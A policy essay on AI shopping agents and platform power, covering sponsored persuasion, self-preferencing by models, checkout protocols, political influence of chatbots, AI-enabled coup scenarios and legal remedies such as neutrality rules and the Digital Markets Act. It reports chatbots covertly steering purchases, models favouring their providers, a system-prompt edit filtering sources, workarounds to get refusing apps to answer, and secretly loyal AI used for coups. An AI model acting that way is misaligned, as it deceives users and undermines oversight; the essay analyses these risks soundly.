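Other companies have rejected advertising, at least for now. PPC Land reports that Perplexity dropped its ad tests in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, and that Anthropic said in February it would keep Claude free of ads.

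An ad below an answer doesn't change the recommendation. Selling the recommendation itself would influence purchases much more. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) showed this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, using two experiments with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When they used a traditional search engine that gave sponsored books better placement, 22.4% chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. The share rose to 61.2% among those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

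A "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, people correctly detected the steering less than 10% of the time. The experiment shows that a platform could steer purchases this way. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers, but a company under pressure to make money would have a strong reason to reconsider.

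Shoppers can sometimes use a short request to stop an agent from steering their purchases, but only if they suspect that it might. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had instructions to promote sponsored products, and found that such a request removed the effect of those instructions in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

### The checkout

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. A merchant applies to join, sends regular updates of its catalogue, and sets up an API that can take orders. The protocol first supported Instant Checkout, which put a "Buy" button inside ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT showed the shopper the total price and, once she confirmed, sent the merchant a payment token in place of her card details. If the merchant accepted the order, the payment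 processor charged her.

The merchant still handled delivery, customer service and returns. It paid OpenAI what Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* calls a small fee. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said the fee didn't affect recommendations, which it called "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user".

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), launched in January 2026 with partners including Shopify, Walmart and Visa, lets a merchant publish a file on its own website listing details such as its services and accepted payment methods. An agent reads the file, then orders through the merchant's API or the Model Context Protocol. The merchant doesn't have to apply to OpenAI or Google to publish the file, but whoever runs an agent still decides whether to recommend the shop. PPC Land reports that a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026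 found only 26 using UCP.

Walmart's partnership with OpenAI was the most prominent test of buying inside ChatGPT. Walmart announced it in October 2025 and began offering about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout the next month. Search Engine Land reports that shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT did so at only a third the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's website. Daniel Danker, Walmart's head of product and design, called the experience "unsatisfying".

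This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two groups may have wanted different things. Instant Checkout also had trouble with orders with more than one item, loyalty schemes and keeping product information accurate, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms*. More importantly, the shoppers who clicked through to Walmart had also started in ChatGPT, so their purchases suggest that an agent can send a shop customers even if few people want to pay inside the chat.

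OpenAI gave up Instant Checkout in March 2026. It now lets merchants use their own checkouts and focuses on helping people find products. Retailers still connect to ChatGPT through ACP, and The Keyword lists seven large ones that do, including Target, Sephora and Best Buy. The Paypers reports that Walmart has put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) says Sephora plans to add a checkout to its own ChatGPT app, so payment inside ChatGPT may return in another form.

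Most people don't yet shop this way. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI revamps its shopping experience*, only 16.7% of American AI users said they start product searches with an AI assistant. In July 2026, the French authority found that agents generally stopped before payment and sent shoppers to the merchant's website.

A platform that doesn't handle a payment can't deduct a commission from it, but it can still charge for referrals or sell ads, as Google has long done without running most shops' checkouts. The end of Instant Checkout therefore removed one way of charging merchants but didn't limit how much they might eventually pay.

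### The record of the sale

The Autorité de la concurrence warns that when a customer buys through an agent, the shop loses information about what she did before buying. The sewing-machine shop would learn her address and what she ordered. The agent's owner might also know that she had considered spending $250, rejected two other machines and asked about quilting. It could use this to sell fabric to her or advertising to a fabric shop.

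A platform could also use what it knows about a customer to raise the price. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that an agent may know better than the seller how much a customer is willing to pay. She asks how someone buying an airline ticket could tell whether the agent had found the best deal or had charged more and taken a cut. Hubbard is arguing from incentives and doesn't show that any company does this.

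Large retailers can protect some of their information by running their own services inside an agent. Etsy told Modern Retail that it was building a ChatGPT app to get more control over the shopping experience than it had with Instant Checkout. A two-person shop is less likely to have the time or money to build and maintain such an app.

### Is it bias or self-preferencing?

An agent can favour its owner's products without anyone having told it to. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, looked for this in programming, where a model often has to choose an outside service for storage, translation or messaging. They tested ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba on 20 kinds of task. For each model, they calculated:

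bias = share of choices going to the linked company − share that unlinked models gave the same company

The unlinked models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. This comparison is necessary because every model can favour the same service, including models with no link to it. An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models generally favoured Google's and Amazon's services.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias. It chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unlinked models when it wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often when it worked as an agent on a ten-file project. All seven linked models tested as agents favored their own companies' services. Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the service choices in later files that had no technical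 need to match. If the sewing-machine shop asked such an agent to build its web store, the shop could become dependent on Google without having chosen it.

Newer versions have replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent. Google may simply have trained its models on more of its own documentation. Self-preferencing in the ordinary sense would require that someone at Google built in the preference, or found it and kept it because it helped the company.

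Changing only the label on a product can show that a model responds to the name of the company that owns it, but not why. Comparing the bare model with the finished agent would give a better clue. If Gemini treated Google's hotel-booking service and a rival's equally through the API, but Google's shopping agent consistently put Google's first, the cause would probably be something Google had added to the agent, such as instructions or a ranking system. Researchers would need to repeat the questions many times, since the two versions also give different answers for other reasons.

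It would also be suspicious if a company's agent suddenly began to favour a new partner just after the two signed a deal, while rival agents showed no similar shift. The strongest evidence would come from inside the company: the agent's instructions, the goals used in training, and messages showing what managers knew. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information or adding a corrective prompt reduced agents' preferences for particular sites. If a company responded to complaints with such fixes when a bias hurt its own products but not when a bias helped them, the bias it left in place would be hard to excuse as accidental.

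Agents could also correct the favouritism of existing platforms. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared several small language models with the algorithm that picks the seller for Amazon's Buy Box. The models gave more weight to price and ratings, while Amazon's algorithm heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. Some of that preference may reflect reliable delivery, but a shopper who cares mainly about price might do better with the models.

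The sewing-machine shop loses the same sale whether the agent's bias is deliberate or accidental, but the shop's options depend on the cause. If one platform deliberately favours its partners, a competing agent may treat the shop better. If training on the same web pages has biased every model against small shops, customers could switch agents and still not find it.

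## Could control of agent platforms become political power?

An agent that can leave a shop out of its answers can also leave out a newspaper or a political candidate. But a company that can only charge more or offer worse terms has market power, not political power. It has political power if it can also pressure people in matters unrelated to the sale, or influence who governs them, and they can't vote it out or easily go elsewhere.

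Control of agents could become political power in four ways. The owners of agent platforms could punish people by shutting them out, or shape what they know about public affairs. Agents could replace the workers and officials whose cooperation owners and rulers now need. Finally, a government could take control of a few AI companies and thereby gain control over everyone who depends on them.

### Exclusion as a punishment

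Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, says these companies want one assistant to handle people's shopping, news, messages and dealings with government. The article, which introduces the Open Markets Institute's November 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that if one or a few companies dominate agents, they could control access to essential services and use that control for political coercion.

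Payment companies already have some of this power. The Lawfare essay points out that credit card processors decide in practice which kinds of goods people can sell online, although no one elected them. A legal business they refuse to serve can still take cash, but it will struggle to sell online.

An agent could give the company that owns it much finer control over users than a social media company has. A social media company usually removes a post after someone has written it, while an agent could refuse to write or send it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the training methods that make models follow rules could also limit what users do, whether or not the rules are legitimate, and that this control would ultimately belong to the companies' chief executives. They accept that a determined attacker can get around such limits, but think most ordinary users can't.

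How much a ban hurts depends on what else people can use. Suppose the owners of the sewing-machine shop campaign against a new data center, and the AI company behind it bans them from its agent. If sales are proportional to traffic and the company accounts for half of the visitors that agents send, the ban would cost the shop at most 2.5% of its sales today and, on the French competition authority's highest forecast, 12.5% in 2030. Few people would give up a campaign to save 2.5% of their sales. If agents one day brought 80% of customers, the ban would cost the shop 40% of its sales, and the owners might keep quiet even if no one threatened them.

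Similarly, an individual who loses her agent can book a doctor's appointment through a website or by phone, as long as the doctor still offers those options. Exclusion would become a serious political weapon only once the older ways of doing things had mostly disappeared. So far, when AI companies have cut off customers such as Windsurf, the disputes have been about rivalry, cost or safety.

### What agents tell people

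A platform's owner can influence what people know without shutting anyone out. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk was then a senior adviser to President Trump.

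xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line to Grok's system prompt without asking anyone, that Musk had nothing to do with it, and that xAI removed it once users complained (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If so, one employee could change what Grok told all its users about two of the most powerful people in the country. Users caught the change only because xAI let them read the system prompt, and they couldn't have seen a similar change to the model's training.

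Five months later, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users accused it of tilting to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). But an owner's control over a model's opinions is imprecise. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk, for example on immigration.

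By October 2026, two leading models favored opposite parties, at least when pressed to choose. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked both models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The models' search results also differed, with Grok's including a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

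Convovo used the API. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused the same question, although Parikh later got them to answer with simple workarounds. OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which is fair, but businesses that depend on its models build on the API. A small company that made a voter guide with GPT could pass on the model's political lean without knowing it. The study doesn't show that either company wanted its model to lean, and because the two models lean in opposite directions, neither company decides what all voters hear.

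A test with real users found much smaller effects. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results suggest that personalisation does more to confirm what people already think than to serve the platform owner's politics.

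Whether deliberate steering could decide an election depends partly on how many voters ask AI about the election. The Princeton researchers cite surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information. Suppose that in a state with one million voters, half of those who ask use the same company's assistant, and it secretly persuades 5% of them to switch sides.

| Share of voters who ask AI | Voters who switch | Change in the winning margin |
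|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2,000 | 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points |
| 40% | 10,000 | 20,000 votes, or 2 percentage points |

The company could decide only a close race. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. A chatbot can push people towards a sponsored e-book without their noticing, but most people probably hold their political views more firmly than their preferences about e-books.

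Democracies have also survived a good deal of manipulation. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites research on seven datasets from X that classified about 20% of accounts as bots on average, and about 43% during the 2020 US election. The essay adds that democracies won't necessarily survive AI just because they survived bots. One reason to agree is that people choose their agents and trust them with private matters, which they don't do with bots. Another is that a popular agent has one owner, whereas many competing groups use bots.

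### Needing fewer people

The most far-reaching arguments about AI and power are about work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps even more because neither can run without people. In the US, workers' pay equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

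If AI does most of this work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and rely on automated police. Citizens can still vote, but the government loses less by ignoring them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries that don't hand work to AI fall behind competitors that do. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces. They would feel empowered, much like the shop owners whose income rises while their bargaining position weakens.

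Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. A government that lives on oil money gains little by educating its people, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that live on AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely that heavily on AI companies, it would be a sign that this loss of interest had begun.

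But oil states have turned out very differently from one another, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies depend on what they think threatens their rule. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shares the money widely. People can therefore keep some power over a government that no longer needs their taxes, if it still fears their votes or anger.

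A ruler with an automated army would have less to fear. That is the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers won't join them. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him.
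- The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to her. Her AI workforce would build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems, and eventually into ones that an army buys.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or break into military computers.

These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and the first two assume that governments or armies rely on it. Coup-plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would also let leaders avoid human checks in civilian government.

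Epoch AI's test of leading models suggests that most employers still need people. Drago and Laine expect large companies to lose office staff before small firms do, because small firms have fewer jobs that are easy to automate.

These arguments differ in how much they depend on agent platforms.

| Source | Does its argument need most people to rely on a few agent platforms? |
|---|---|
| Open Markets Institute | Yes. If people could easily switch agents, no owner could coerce them. |
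| Kulveit and colleagues | No. People would lose influence even if every employer owned its AI. |
| Drago and Laine | Mostly no, but their prediction that AI companies will collect a charge on all economic activity does. |
| Forethought | No. Keeping the best AI for a few people requires few leading developers, but it doesn't require dependent customers. |

A country with a hundred equally good AI suppliers could still automate its army, so helping the sewing-machine shop switch agents would do little to prevent a coup. Kulveit and colleagues worry that power might pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to a small group of people. Even if these arguments are convincing, they are not reasons to think that agent platforms will centralize power.

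Agent platforms could still speed up the loss of influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to lobby for laws that make replacing them easier, which increases their profits further. This is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call mutual reinforcement between the economy and the state.

### The government behind the company

A government that wants to stop millions of small firms from doing something normally has to watch and punish them one by one. If they all rent their agents from three companies, it only has to pressure those companies. Colville therefore worries about both AI companies and the states with influence over them.

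The US Department of Justice has already used this shortcut by asking Apple to remove apps the department disliked. The clearest case in AI is the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The government cited security, and there is no sign that it wanted to punish opponents. But a similar order would work just as well against critics if no court stopped it.

Foreign customers have the least protection. If a German firm loses its agent because of an order from Washington, the people who run the firm can't vote against the officials who issued the order. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* that European AI firms depend on American AI companies and cloud providers that also compete with them.

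Owning part of an AI company would give a government another way to control it. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls a proposal for the US government to take stakes in AI companies fundamentally unworkable. Such stakes would give the public some of the profits, which might ease the problem that Drago and Laine describe, but they would also give officials a financial interest in the success of companies they are supposed to regulate.

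A government can gain this kind of control only if the company complies or can't win in court. The danger is therefore greatest where courts are already weak, although a government that can ignore judges has other ways to silence people. Agent platforms would still make silencing people easier, because the government could reach more of them with fewer orders.

### What could hold this power back

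Governments can also regulate these companies or break them up. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* recalls that Senator John Sherman, after whom the main US antitrust law is named, argued that a country that rejects kings should not accept one over the necessities of life. Earlier platforms gained much influence but never came to rule. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that large technology companies lobbied hard against two EU laws on platforms, including the Digital Markets Act. The EU passed both in 2022 and has since used the Digital Markets Act to fine Google.

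This is good evidence that a functioning government can resist a rich company, but it is less reassuring about a government that controls the company or no longer needs its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to restrain the economy increases dependence on the state while AI may be weakening it.

Rival suppliers are another protection. If one company bans the shop owners for their campaign, they can move to a competitor. Voters can compare Grok with ChatGPT. Colville agrees that the risks are lower where people can easily change agents. But Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash in the industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals. Competition also offers no protection when the same government order binds every supplier.

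People might fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse, and shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People have often organised against new technologies or changed how society used them. There is already some opposition to AI companies. For example, ChatGPT uninstalls rose after OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense.

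Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to become less effective. A strike doesn't hurt an employer that has no workers, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest before that happens, while people still have jobs to walk out of. He also expects the conflict itself to be disruptive.

### Fewer suppliers or less misuse

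There is a serious argument for having few suppliers. A regulator can inspect three companies more easily than 300. A company that runs its own model can also refuse to help someone make a biological weapon and ban that person, but nobody can take back a model once someone has downloaded it.

More suppliers of AI agents make misuse more likely but political coercion harder. A criminal needs only one supplier to let a dangerous request through, while a powerful politician who wants to ban a critic needs every supplier to agree.

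| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one helps the criminal | Chance that all ban the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.1% |

Which risk matters more depends on how bad each outcome would be. One biological attack could kill far more people than a political ban would silence, but a coup could affect everyone in a country for decades. The calculation also assumes that suppliers decide independently. If all ten suppliers obey the same government order, the critic is no safer than with three suppliers.

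Those who worry about concentration have two main answers. One, from Drago and Laine, is to make misuse less damaging, for example through better defences against disease and cyberattacks, so that governments have less reason to centralize AI. This would help with both misuse and concentration, but defences take time to build, and a dangerous model could become widely available before they are ready.

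Forethought expects AI developers to withhold their systems' most dangerous capabilities from the public because of the risk of misuse. It recommends that developers share these capabilities with several independent organisations, so that no one person has sole access to them. A parliament's own experts, for example, could then check what the government's AI can do. Forethought also recommends that governments avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

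Small businesses mostly need agents for tasks that aren't dangerous. The sewing-machine shop wants one that can answer customers and count stock. Ten companies could sell that service even if only a few vetted laboratories were allowed to use AI to design viruses. The need to restrict dangerous abilities is therefore a weak reason to concentrate ordinary business agents in a few companies.

Deciding which abilities count as dangerous, however, is itself a source of power. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, for instance, had a safety reason but could also hold back its competitors. If a company or government benefits from where it draws the line, someone independent of both needs to be able to see and challenge the rule.

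## Which legal duties could limit the platforms' control, and at what cost?

A law could let outsiders challenge an AI company's rules, whatever the company's reasons for them. The main legal options differ in which companies they bind and how violations would be discovered.

| Option | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality rule | Treating similar customers of a model differently without good reason | Model suppliers | Customers compare prices, speed and refusals |
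| EU Digital Markets Act | A fixed list of practices, such as favouring one's own services in rankings | Companies that the European Commission has named as gatekeepers | Rivals complain, or the Commission investigates |
| Right to use one's own agent | Blocking an agent merely because it is software | Platforms where users have accounts | The platform turns the agent away |
| Competition law | Abusing a dominant position, or agreeing with rivals not to compete | Dominant companies in the first case, all companies in the second | Victims complain, and officials demand internal documents |

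### Equal treatment for a model's customers

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their neutrality proposal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. English courts have applied a similar duty to inns since at least the fourteenth century, and US regulators later applied it to telephone and broadband companies.

Their sample statute would forbid a model supplier from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to new versions. A supplier could still sell faster service at a higher price, but it couldn't reserve the best terms for companies it owns or has invested in. The statute would also ban fees for switching models or using several at once. A supplier couldn't use private information from a customer's app to compete with that app, and it would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing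 service.

Ramzanali and Rajan say this law would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That depends on the meaning of "similarly situated", which the statute doesn't define. If it means customers who buy the same service in similar amounts, Anthropic would have had to treat Windsurf like any other coding agent. But Anthropic could argue that Windsurf was in a different position from independent coding agents because OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy it. If a court agreed, the rule would be weakest where suppliers have the most reason to discriminate. Otherwise, Anthropic might have to sell Claude to OpenAI itself.

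The statute's ban on favouring affiliates when computing power is short would be easier to apply. Suppose demand is 1,000 units of computing, including 400 for the supplier's own coding agent, but the supplier can provide only 900. An equal cut would reduce everyone's supply by 10%. If the supplier spared its own agent, the other customers would lose 100 of their 600 units, or about 17%. An inspector could find this unequal cut in the supplier's records without deciding which customers are alike. A minimum notice period would be even easier to apply and would have helped Windsurf, but the statute doesn't include one.

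Refusals made for safety are harder to judge. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for illegal activity, for the AI projects of hostile governments, and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. But their draft clause on malicious activity needs repair. It is presumably meant to let suppliers guard against such activity, but read literally, it only establishes that the law doesn't require them to. Even a corrected clause might not cover a supplier that sends an honest biologist's questions to a weaker model because it can't tell her from a terrorist. The supplier would have to convince a court that its rule was reasonable, which would be easier if it vetted all customers the same way.

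Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to develop frontier models would be more vulnerable under this law, because training a model is legal and Anthropic uses its own models to do it. Hiding the limits would probably also have broken the law, because it requires suppliers to post their policies on service quality somewhere easy to find, and one paragraph in a very long document hardly meets that requirement.

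An independent agent maker could detect some discrimination by sending identical requests from several accounts, but it couldn't see what the supplier gives its own agent. Checking that would require someone with the power to inspect the supplier's records. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open whether that should be the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency.

Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee prices that let rivals stay in business. In the earlier example with three heavy users, the maker of an independent coding agent lost $1,350 a month at API prices, while the model supplier earned $325 from its own agent. Under a neutrality rule, the supplier could charge its own agent division the same API prices on paper. The division would report a $1,350 loss, but the company would still earn $325 and the independent maker would still lose $1,350.

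The most serious objection is that suppliers might sell less to outsiders. A company that must offer rivals every model on equal terms may prefer to keep its best one for its own agent. The statute might forbid this, since it covers access to new versions and counts a supplier's own businesses among its customers. But then a company could be sued whenever it released a model first in its own app. The statute would also apply to very small suppliers, because it has no size threshold and defines a foundation model so broadly that it would include much ordinary machine-learning software.

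### What the Digital Markets Act reaches

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission can name a company as a gatekeeper only for listed types of service, such as operating systems, search engines, web browsers and virtual assistants. AI models aren't on the list, although the cloud services that run them are. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, points out that a company like OpenAI can't become a gatekeeper through its AI services unless they fit one of the existing types.

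The Act protects agents from the companies behind phone and computer operating systems better than it protects shops from agents. The Commission has already named the companies behind iOS, Android and Windows as gatekeepers, so their duties apply now. Most of the duties that would help shops apply only if the Commission also names the agent.

| Article | Duty | What it could do for agents or shops | Limit |
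|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Let users remove preinstalled apps and choose alternatives | A phone owner could replace Gemini with another agent | The gatekeeper must show a menu of rival agents only if its own agent is a named service |
| 6(7) | Give rivals the same access to a device's features | A rival agent could do on an Android phone what Gemini does | Agents need such deep access that this is technically hard |
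| 6(5) | Don't favour one's own services in rankings | An agent couldn't put its owner's shop first | The agent must be a named search engine or virtual assistant |
| 6(9) and 6(10) | Let users and businesses obtain their data | A user could take her records to a new agent | The agent must be a named service |
| 6(11) | Share search data with rival search engines | A chatbot that searches the web could improve its results | It doesn't cover the data that virtual assistants collect |

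"Virtual assistant" is the most natural category for an agent, because the Act defines it as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions". The fit will get worse if agents start to act on needs that users never expressed. The Act also undercounts a virtual assistant's business users, because it includes only developers who have made their apps available through the assistant. The sewing-machine shop might get half its customers from an agent and still not count, because the agent simply found its website. The Commission could correct the counting rule without reopening the whole Act.

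The Commission has shown little interest in larger changes. ICLE reports that in its first review of the Act, due in May 2026, the Commission found the law fit for purpose and saw no need to amend it. Its staff accepted that the Act can't deal with every competition problem in AI and said that ordinary competition law would have to cover the rest. The Commission has concentrated on companies it had already named. In proceedings against Google, it has sought equal access to Android for rival AI services and fair access to Google's search data for rivals, including chatbots that search the web. It is also checking whether AI Overviews favour Google's own services.

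Enforcing the ranking duty against agents would be difficult even with a designation, because their answers vary so much. Investigators would probably need thousands of answers, along with the agent's instructions and training goals.

ICLE mainly objects that extending the Act would be premature. Business models are still changing, and a regulator that guesses wrong could stop companies from trying better ones. ICLE also argues that AI markets don't resemble the markets the Act was written for. Users of a model gain little when more people use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly despite the large companies' advantages in data. The Act mainly targets companies that run a gateway and also sell their own services through it, whereas a new AI company might become a gateway without selling its own services that way.

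These arguments are stronger for models than for shopping agents, which become more useful to merchants as they gain shoppers. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell agents that compete with their customers' agents, so they too have the conflict of interest that motivated the Act. ICLE itself accepts that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers become entrenched.

As long as agents bring shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, delaying ranking duties for agents probably does shops little harm. Waiting to open phones to rival agents could do more harm, because users might have few agents to choose from later.

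### A right to use one's own agent

The Act gives agents access to a phone's features, but it doesn't give a shopper the right to let her agent use her Amazon account. Zhang and Xu propose a "delegation right" that would let an account holder authorise software to act in her name, doing only what she may already do by hand. She could withdraw that permission at any time. The right wouldn't let an agent evade security checks or copy a platform's data in bulk, and it wouldn't give the agent's maker its own right of access.

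Zhang and Xu treat the power to refuse an agent as a property right, because whoever holds it can demand a larger share of the gains. They assume the user, the agent's maker and the platform split those gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the three could join the deal.

Suppose an agent creates $90 of value a year by operating a user's account. The user, the agent's maker and the platform are all essential if the platform can block the agent, so each gets $30. Now suppose the user has a delegation right, and she and the agent's maker could create $60 without the platform's help. The platform then adds $30 only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share falls to $10 and the other two get $40 each. An agent maker that must spend $32 adapting its software to the platform will do so for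 $40 but not for $30. The platform's veto would therefore prevent a net gain of $58 ($90 minus $32).

But suppose a $5 security measure would prevent $20 of harm to other people. If the agent's maker has an unconditional right, it earns $8 without the measure and $3 with it, so it leaves the measure out.

Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation", which protects an agent only if it meets a set standard. The agent would have to keep records that auditors can check, respect traffic limits and collect no more data than it needs. If the maker skipped the $5 security measure, the platform could block its agent again and the maker would lose $2, so it would pay for the measure. Zhang and Xu's own simulations are also illustrations rather than estimates of what would happen on a real platform.

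An agent's maker would notice at once if a platform blocked the agent. It would be harder to prove that the platform had slowed the agent down, shown it worse prices, or cited a security problem as an excuse. The strongest objection to certification is that platforms could write the standard to exclude agents they dislike, or the largest AI companies could write it to make compliance too expensive for small rivals.

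*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025), an essay in Lawfare, argues for a broader right of access to people's data and to the online systems they depend on. Boulos says antitrust law is not enough because it corrects the abuses of monopolies, while companies throughout the industry block agents. Salesforce, for example, changed its terms to stop the AI search company Glean from using data from Slack. Boulos also thinks discrimination law would not help, because it protects particular groups and these blocks affect everyone. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

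Congress is considering a much narrower duty. The bipartisan ACCESS Act would make large platforms build interfaces through which outside agents could examine a user's personal data and potentially remove it, but it wouldn't entitle those agents to buy goods.

A general right of access could also strengthen the largest AI companies. If most shoppers use ChatGPT, a law that opens every store to shoppers' agents would mainly give OpenAI access. The sewing-machine shop would lose its right to turn agents away, which is one of its few sources of bargaining power. Limiting the duty to large platforms would let the shop keep that right and still cover the stores whose refusals matter most to shoppers.

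### Old law, applied sooner

Competition law could limit the platforms' control without a new statute. The Reuters reporter Jody Godoy reported that Gail Slater, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2025 that officials may properly investigate companies that shut others out of key AI inputs and distribution channels. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a less worried official, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". Baasch pointed to at least five leading AI labs that keep overtaking each other. This competition should ease worries about the price of new models, but it helps less if a shop can't easily leave the agent it already uses.

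An ordinary competition case comes after the damage, because officials have to define the market, prove that the company dominates it and show that its conduct was abusive. In the Google shopping case, the Commission's decision came more than nine years after the conduct began. An interim order can arrive within months, as the Commission's order on WhatsApp shows, but some of these orders will be wrong because officials issue them before they have proved the whole case.

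Suppose a platform's block costs rival agents $5 million a month if it is illegal, while an order to lift it costs the platform $2 million a month if the block turns out to be legal. With probability p that the block is illegal, an interim order reduces the expected loss if:

5p > 2(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 29%, so officials who waited until they were 90% sure would often wait too long. The threshold would be lower if the block would permanently drive startups out of business, and higher if opening the platform exposed users to fraud.

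The Autorité de la concurrence wants governments to make full use of existing law before they write more. It prefers to begin with soft law, such as non-binding guidance, and says that any new rules should come from the EU rather than from individual countries. Most of the companies and institutions it consulted wanted stable rules and doubted that lawmakers could keep up with the technology, though some presumably also wanted to avoid new duties.

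The authority asks competition officials to watch large companies' investments in rival agent makers, and to check whether people can in practice replace the agent that comes with a device. It also wants the criteria by which agents choose and rank services to be scrutinized. Its most concrete suggestion is that the Commission consider naming the marketplaces where cloud companies distribute AI models as gatekeeper services. The Commission would then guarantee agent makers and model developers access to these marketplaces and fair visibility on them.

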